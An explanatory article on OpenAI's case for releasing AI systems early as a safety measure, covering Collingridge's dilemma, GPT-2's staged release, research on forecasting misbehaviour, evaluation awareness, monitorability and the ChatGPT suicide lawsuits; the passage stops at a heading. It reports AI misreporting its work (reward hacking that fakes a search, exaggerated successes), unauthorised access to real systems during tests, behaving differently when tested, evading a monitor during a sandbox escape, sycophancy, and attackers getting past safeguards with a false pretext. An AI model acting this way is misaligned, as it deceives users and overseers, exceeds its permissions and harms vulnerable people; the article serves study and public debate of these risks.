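# Releasing AI systems early to learn about catastrophic risk: the argument and its critics

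## What the argument claims and where it came from

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that releasing AI systems to the public early is itself a safety measure, because developers and society learn from today's weaker systems what they will need to know when stronger ones could cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that OpenAI is describing an ordinary product strategy as safety work, and that today's users are harmed in the process.

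OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public and using what the developer observes in use to make the next one safer. The dispute concerns two kinds of harm. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large or irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Present harm is injury that AI products are now causing or contributing to, whether to their users or to other people.

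The company has made its case piecemeal, over several years and in several documents. Put together, the case has five steps:

1. Public use reveals failures that tests before release miss.
2. The harm that AI products do at this stage is tolerable.
3. The developer corrects the failures it finds.
4. The lessons hold for later and stronger systems.
5. Society uses the time to adapt.

The argument fails if any one step fails. If laboratory tests could find the same failures, the developer would learn nothing new from release. If the harm is already grave, the lessons don't justify it, and if the developer leaves a known fault in place, knowing about it protects nobody. The fourth step depends on transfer, the degree to which a lesson learned from one system holds for a later, more capable one. Without transfer, a developer gets good at making weak systems safe but is no better prepared for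 dangerous ones. A company could drop the fifth step and make the narrower argument that it alone learns from release, but OpenAI has claimed the wider benefit since at least 2023.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Iterative deployment is an answer to a problem older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A better-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", appears in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

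A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives reasons for both halves of the dilemma. Many effects of a technology become visible only after people have deployed it at scale and arranged their habits and institutions around it. By then, some groups also have an interest in keeping it in use.

People can learn about a new technology's effects in two ways. Learning by doing means using the technology at growing scale and seeing what happens. Learning by waiting means relying on time and research without scaling it up. Iterative deployment is learning by doing in steps that are meant to be small enough that mistakes do little harm.

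Collingridge's views partly support OpenAI's argument. As Genus and Stirling explain, he put little faith in better forecasting. He wanted decisions that people could make in small steps and reverse, and technologies whose errors show quickly and cost little to repair. He even held that society should avoid decisions it cannot make in small steps.

He also set out what makes a technology hard to correct, and this part of his work is less helpful to the company's case. Competition can narrow the options until rivals are only racing along the same path. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure all make it harder to change course. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company in terms close to these in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where he wrote of buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small, and of pushing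 to build data centres all around the world. A company can make very large investments like these even if it releases its models gradually.

The dilemma has exceptions. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s, often through regulation that lagged behind the technology and then caught up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But the article counts late regulation as a success only where the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. Catastrophic risks may not meet that condition. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

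### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first faced the question in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to publish the full model because it feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

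In May OpenAI named its method "staged release", which means giving access to one system in steps, by model size or by group of users, with a review between steps. Iterative deployment, by contrast, runs across a succession of systems. OpenAI staged GPT-2 in both ways at once. The public received the second-smallest of four sizes, while selected partners in AI and security received the two largest. The third size followed in August and the full model in November.

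Between release stages, OpenAI and its partners studied what the model could do. In a Cornell University study described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model.

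OpenAI published its final review in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. On a ten-point credibility scale, the full model scored 6.91 and the next smaller model 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown, in tests with four ideologies, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

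This is weak evidence for the five-step argument. The procedure worked in the sense that each release waited for findings and the findings influenced the decision. But most of those findings came from studies by OpenAI and its partners, which did not require the public to have the model. The company learned from public use mainly that little had happened.

Another weakness of the method is that a leak can cut it short, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) illustrates with a later case. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days. The weights are the file of trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its developer.

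OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In 2020 it instead sold access through an API, an interface that lets other developers build on a model running on OpenAI's computers. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it made this change to help pay for research, including safety research, and to be able to respond to misuse and widen access over time. The API also gave iterative deployment its present form, in which the developer can observe how people use a system and can alter or withdraw it. Most releases since have been public deployments, meaning that anyone who signs up or pays can use the system.

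### OpenAI's statements from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI set out the general argument in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that if weaker versions were deployed first, developers and society would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also argued that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong.

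The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, restated the point in simpler terms. People can prepare better, both for the politics of AI and for alignment, when they have concrete systems to think about. (Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.)

In these early statements, OpenAI attached conditions to iterative deployment. In 2023 it said that the balance between the benefits and dangers of release could shift, and promised to change its plans significantly if that happened. It also said it was important for companies like itself to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI repeated the first step of the argument, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and paired it with a set of internal rules, the Preparedness Framework. Under those rules, the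 company would not deploy a model that it rated a "High" or "Critical" risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium".

In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI acknowledged that, in the areas the framework covers, its confidence in releasing models had so far come from the models' own limitations. Even without safeguards, they had been too weak to pose severe risks, though OpenAI expected that to change soon. This admission bears on the step about tolerable harm, because it means the absence of catastrophe up to that point did not test the company's safeguards.

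OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gives the fullest theoretical statement of the argument. The company had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous" world, it wrote, developers can only practise for that moment, and they learn about safety by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power requires. OpenAI now saw the world as "continuous", with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that world, it argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

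Much of the argument depends on whether progress will stay that smooth. The company qualified its claim, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also expected some models to be too risky for general release, and said it might restrict these to trusted users or test them only in controlled settings.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. In an earlier version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution of that approach "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI has since changed the word to "outsized".

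Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, objected publicly, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the 2019 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and that none of this had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

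OpenAI's documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. The factors the company listed in explaining its May release included how easily people could use each model size to produce coherent text, how soon others might replicate the model, what evidence of use it had, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses, but not a sudden arrival of AGI.

It is harder to settle whether the caution was excessive. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. Brundage grants that immediate release would probably have turned out well, but denies that it would have been responsible given the information available then. Mowshowitz similarly argues that releasing in steps lets a developer test the belief that nothing bad will happen while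 it can still switch the model off. This was only partly true of GPT-2, because OpenAI could have stopped before releasing the next size but could not recall the versions it had already published.

Jack Clark, who also signed the announcement, has since grown warier of using imagined future risks to justify present policy. Simon Willison quotes his warning that governments seldom give back powers once they have them. Clark still supports the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

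In April 2026, Altman wrote that the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights was in retrospect "a misplaced worry", but that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he described as one of the most important things the company had worked out. His verdict differs from Brundage's, but his account of the history is closer to Brundage's than to the 2025 statement, which presented GPT-2 as an example of the approach that iterative deployment had replaced. The burden of proof remains in dispute. Brundage feared that a company that remembers its caution as a mistake would demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding a model back, and would otherwise "just keep shipping".

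### The strategy in 2026

Altman's principles also widened the strategy. He argued that no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone, and called for defences across society, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen and the use of AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He described this work as an expansion of iterative deployment, and said that OpenAI must also build safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment. He expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. This places more weight on the fifth step than OpenAI had before, because society now has to build defences as well as get used to the technology.

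Within four months, OpenAI faced a problem that iterative deployment had not addressed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and warned that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company were growing. Internal deployment is a company's use of a system it built, before or without public release. If a system is already dangerous at that stage, a careful release comes too late to be the main safeguard.

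By OpenAI's own reasoning, holding such a system back also has a downside, because society cannot adapt to a level of capability it has not experienced. Holding it back widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best system a company uses itself and the best one the public can use.

### Anthropic's different reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also releases its systems to the public. Its founders include Clark and two other signatories of the GPT-2 announcement, but it has justified its work differently. In a 2023 statement of its core views, Anthropic argued that safety research requires access to the most capable models, because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably. In its view, a laboratory that stayed far behind the frontier out of caution would slow vital safety research.

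This argument supports building frontier models but does not by itself require selling them. Anthropic expected its evidence to come mostly from computational experiments, meaning the training and evaluation of models, whereas OpenAI emphasises what happens once people use the models. Anthropic warned against letting research done for safety speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It also did not want to assume that solutions to today's problems would solve future ones, some of which might appear only when systems can deceive people.

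The statement does give two reasons that favour building products. The first is that an organisation needs practice in quickly building the latest safety research into real systems. The second is that if alignment work makes models more valuable to customers, other developers have an incentive to invest in it. Some readers found these reasons insufficient. When the statement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one commenter asked why Anthropic would deploy Claude publicly, since doing so seemed likely only to intensify the race between companies, and suggested that Anthropic say so explicitly if the reason was to fund research.

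Anthropic is not always the more cautious of the two companies. When OpenAI slowed down over Astra in August 2026, Anthropic held that its own most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Two kinds of critic

Critics of iterative deployment often disagree with each other. Some fear catastrophe and think lessons from today's systems will not apply to the systems that could cause one. Others object to what companies are doing to the public now, regardless of what happens later.

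The fear of catastrophe is clear in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who does not claim to speak for the whole institute. The reply points out that "continuous" does not mean slow. OpenAI itself expects AGI to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, beginning within a few years, and the reply argues that being able to predict such a change would not make it manageable. It also rejects scientific uncertainty as a reason to proceed. It argues that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that may kill everyone, and that a company that believes its product could cause extinction must show that it will not.

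Mowshowitz shares much of this fear but accepts iterative deployment for now, provided that developers take proper precautions and use it partly to find out when to stop. In an interview with Nolan, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a narrower doubt about whether lessons from one system apply to the next. He said the method works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but some of OpenAI's new systems may differ significantly from earlier ones.

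Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, objected on other grounds. He told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing, and that it was a way to hype AGI and an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. His nonprofit also campaigns on the larger dangers of AI, so a critic can hold both objections.

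The remedies can still conflict. MIRI's author wants OpenAI to speak about extinction more often and more plainly, which could easily sound like more hype to a critic like Marcus. Longer private testing would address much of Marcus's complaint, but it would do little for someone who thinks the danger lies in building the system at all. It would also mean that companies used their most capable models internally for longer before anyone outside had seen them.

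## What public use reveals that laboratory tests miss

OpenAI's case for early release starts from the claim that public use of a model will expose failures that pre-release tests miss. The company learns from such a failure only if someone there notices it, works out what went wrong and writes a test that later models must pass.

### From a conversation to a new test

When a person uses a model through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the company usually keeps a log of the conversation. If the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, the log includes its actions. There are too many logs for staff to read, so classifiers (automatic graders, now often language models themselves) pick out conversations that resemble a known kind of trouble. Users draw attention to others by complaining, as they did in April 2025 about the sycophancy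 (flattery and agreement at the expense of truth) of an updated GPT-4o. Staff investigate these cases and decide whether they are oddities or part of a pattern. If they find a new pattern, they describe it, write a test for it and run the test on later models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it keeps expanding its tests to capture new capabilities and changes in how people use its systems.

OpenAI has tracked a fault called "calculator hacking", which appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn training rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues track it from model to model as one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each with its own fixed grading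 instructions.

A classifier for known faults would probably have missed calculator hacking at first, because nobody had yet described it. OpenAI therefore also runs open-ended audits, which use an automated system to search conversations for kinds of misbehaviour not yet identified.

### Why rare failures need scale

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million. If *p* is the probability of failure in a single conversation, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is about 1% in 10,000 test conversations and 99.995% in ten million, a number that a popular chatbot reaches quickly.

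| How often the model fails | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 conversations | In one million | In ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that passes every test can still fail many times in public use. If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in ten million conversations.

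Finding the failure is harder than the table suggests. Suppose ten million conversations contain ten failures, and a classifier catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary conversations. Staff then have to find the nine real failures among about 10,000 false alarms.

The formula also treats test conversations as a random sample of real ones, which they seldom are. Testers look for trouble, and a tester who knows which situation provokes a failure may produce it in a handful of attempts. Scale matters most for failures that nobody thought to look for. But large-scale use is a poor way to discover a failure that could cause a catastrophe the first time it happens, because a developer cannot safely wait for the ten million conversations in which it is almost certain to occur.

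### Replaying real conversations

The study by Williams and colleagues provides a good measure of how much real use adds to laboratory tests. They took real conversations between users and an older model, removed the model's last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. This let them search the new replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour and count the familiar kinds to forecast their rates after release. Once the model was released, they repeated the count on live traffic to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

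For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 categories, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools, before they looked at the figures from live use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across this and earlier releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

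The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from real use that made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in 7, about as many as guessing would.

Over all 20 categories, replay predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as simply assuming the previous model's rates would hold, largely because many of the rates had hardly changed. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2, a 21-fold error. They attributed most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service, and estimated that without those differences no forecast would have been off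 by more than a factor of about 2.5.

All of this concerned ordinary product faults. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, so it still relies on targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for rare and severe failures. These include the failures that matter most to the argument about catastrophe.

It is less clear whether the findings required public release. The replayed conversations existed only because OpenAI had released earlier models, which supports its argument. But when the researchers retrospectively applied their audit to a replay for GPT-5.1, they detected calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have found the fault before any user encountered it. A developer with many real conversations has less to learn about common faults from releasing another model, though those conversations go out of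 date because people use more capable models differently.

The conversations used to forecast a model's failures need not come from a company's own customers. Between 2023 and 2024, the WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for explicit consent to publish anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private traffic. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not trigger the same failures as current ones. Still, the result suggests that volunteers who give informed consent could supply much of the data.

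OpenAI also used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, drawing on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to coding agents running on GPT-5.4. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harm that the researchers wanted to predict, so they had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had enough information about the original task, a model could distinguish real runs from simulated ones no better than chance. GPT-5.5 turned out to be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI learned this without any public use of either model.

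### Serious failures inside the company

Anthropic's largest published search of this kind also used internal records, and its findings relate more closely to catastrophic risk. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

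Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not discover until August that they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

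A developer can evidently have hundreds of millions of records to search, even excluding customer conversations. Public use might not have exposed these incidents, because the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. Knowing where to look was also more useful than scale. The first three incidents came from a set of transcripts less than a thousandth the size of the final one. The fourth went unnoticed for about seven months in records the company already had, which shows that logging a failure does not ensure that a developer learns from it.

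### What only the public can show

Employees and test partners are poor stand-ins for people who want to cause harm or people in distress, so early release can reveal more about how these groups use a system.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected and stopped a spying campaign by a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude's coding tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic also noticed that Claude exaggerated its successes to the attackers, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work.

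Laboratory tests could have measured whether Claude was able to carry out such tasks, but not whether a state-backed group was already using it for them or how the group would get round the safeguards. Learning this did require a publicly available product, and the finding concerned cyberattack, one of the areas of severe risk that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. But the attackers had already broken into organisations by the time anyone discovered what they were doing.

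Most of the misuse companies report is more mundane. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, including some that ran scams and covert influence campaigns. It judged that these groups mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods and did not gain new attack capabilities from it. This is useful evidence about how people misuse AI, but it covers only the accounts OpenAI caught.

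Companies also study ordinary use. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, has a language model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries and discards very small groups. Analysts can read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. The method can reveal patterns that are invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each request looked innocent. In June 2025 the company applied it to about 4.5 million conversations and found that people turned to Claude for emotional support, advice on personal matters or companionship in 2.9% of them. The study required public use, since no test could have shown what people would choose to talk about, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk.

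### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can change how the model behaves. When it does, more test conversations do not help. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published new evidence on the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

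The 96% measures how often the model raised the question, whether or not it acted differently as a result. The model was also right to suspect a test. A model would undermine laboratory results if it could tell tests from real use and behaved differently in each.

Models can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classed at least 98.9% of the records from each set of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", gave many of the tests away. While being tested for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

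The evidence on what models do when they know they are being tested is more mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

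Anthropic's own figures suggest that awareness of being tested can affect what Claude does. A judge model examines readings of Claude's internal activity and scores how much this awareness shaped its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold for a concrete effect, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

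OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. The correct purpose moved its results substantially in one direction, and an incorrect purpose moved them in the other. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

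These results may conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added also told the model what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked as a statement of purpose. If so, a model may look too good when it correctly guesses that a test is about honesty and too bad when it mistakes the test for one of skill. Either way, the developer can't infer the model's ordinary behaviour directly from the score.

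Defenders of early release can fairly cite this evidence. If models recognise tests and behave differently in them, the surest way to learn how they behave in real use is to observe it, and better test questions will not entirely solve the problem. The 96% figure is particularly helpful to these defenders because it comes from a government institute with nothing to sell. But replayed conversations avoid much of the problem, since GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of them as tests, close to its 5.4% for real ones. The evidence therefore strongly supports the need for real conversations, but gives less support to releasing each new model to collect them. Good behaviour in everyday conversations, whether replayed or live, may also give false reassurance about more dangerous systems.

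### What companies cannot see

Developers can learn from real use only if they can recognise failures in the logs. They often monitor agents by having another model read the agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that this is getting harder because many of the properties that make it possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

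One reason is that models need to write down less of their working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the institute was testing a version with its safeguards switched off, so the 45% figure is little guide to how often a released model would escape, but it does show how much a monitor could miss. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most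 complicated actions.

Privacy also limits what developers can observe. OpenAI's replay study used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, coding agents and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. These restrictions are sensible, and people who talk to a chatbot about their health or marriage have good reason to want them. But they exclude much professional use, and anyone with something to hide would presumably choose settings that keep their conversations out of such studies. When people run a model from published weights, the developer may have no logs at all.

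Even a complete log of a conversation doesn't record what the user does afterwards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has said that AI companies see only a narrow slice of their effects on the world. A company generally can't tell whether someone who asked about a medicine took it, or whether someone who talked at length about loneliness stopped calling their friends. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its study of emotional support, which could measure how people expressed themselves during a conversation but not how they felt or what happened to them later. OpenAI's replay study was narrower still, because its graders marked only the model's last reply in each conversation. That is enough to catch a false claim about a web search, but it would be a poor way to detect a dependence that builds up over months. Harm to someone who never used the product, such as the victim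 of a scam, may leave no recognisable trace in the logs.

Outsiders who want to check what a company has learned rarely get the data. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do. Auditors also usually lack the models' raw reasoning. When Williams and colleagues withheld this reasoning from their own graders, the average error in forecasting misaligned behaviour on the WildChat conversations rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance.

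Anthropic's search shows why outside access matters. While collecting material to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found the transcripts that its first search had missed. If it hadn't been collecting that material, the January incident might have gone unnoticed for longer.

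## How much harm is done meanwhile, and who bears it

The second step of OpenAI's argument is that its products do only tolerable harm at this stage. Sam Altman restated it on 11 April 2025 in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at the TED conference. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and the loss of control over self-improving models as the big risks. He treated disinformation, and models "saying things that they don't like", as separate, lesser worries. He said he was proud of OpenAI's safety record. Anderson objected that a good record proves little about a technology whose power is growing exponentially. Altman replied that the stakes do rise, but that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

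OpenAI had used the same phrase in 2023. In both cases it was comparing present systems with future ones, and the claim is plausible as a comparison. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when Altman spoke, and a product can gravely harm some of its users without threatening society as a whole.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on the day of the interview. Five months later, his father, Matthew Raine, quoted Altman's remark in his *Written Testimony* (2025) to a US Senate subcommittee and asked, "low stakes for who?"

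### The Raine case and the other lawsuits

Adam's parents did not know he was suicidal. They found his conversations with ChatGPT about a week after his death, when they got into his phone. Raine told the senators that his son first used the chatbot for help with homework, and that over several months it became his closest companion. The family alleges that it validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger, gave him information about methods and offered to write a note. They believe OpenAI's systems flagged his messages and that nobody at the company acted.

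The family sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already blocked requests to protect copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. They also blame the sycophancy of GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

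OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it called the death a tragedy and said Adam had described several years of risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began before he used ChatGPT. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

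Each side cites a count that may be accurate but proves less than it seems to. The Raines found that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But a message that recommends a crisis line may also mention suicide, so the total doesn't separate help from encouragement. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals doesn't cover what ChatGPT said in its other replies. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to senators, Raine said that ChatGPT often gave no warning, continued the conversation when it did give one, and had itself suggested to Adam how to get past its refusals.

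The full transcripts would settle some of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI later said that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed. Even the full transcripts could not show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, which is the hardest question in the case.

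The Raine suit is now one of many. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court found that the cases raised common questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents some of the plaintiffs. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These rulings did not decide whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death or illness.

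More suits followed in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), had no history of mental health problems before he talked with ChatGPT and died by suicide. If the evidence confirms this, OpenAI could not point to years of earlier risk, as it did in its answer to the Raines. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis from which they are now recovering.

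In the same week, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. These cases therefore depend partly on what OpenAI told the public. Iowa has added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

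### How many users are in distress

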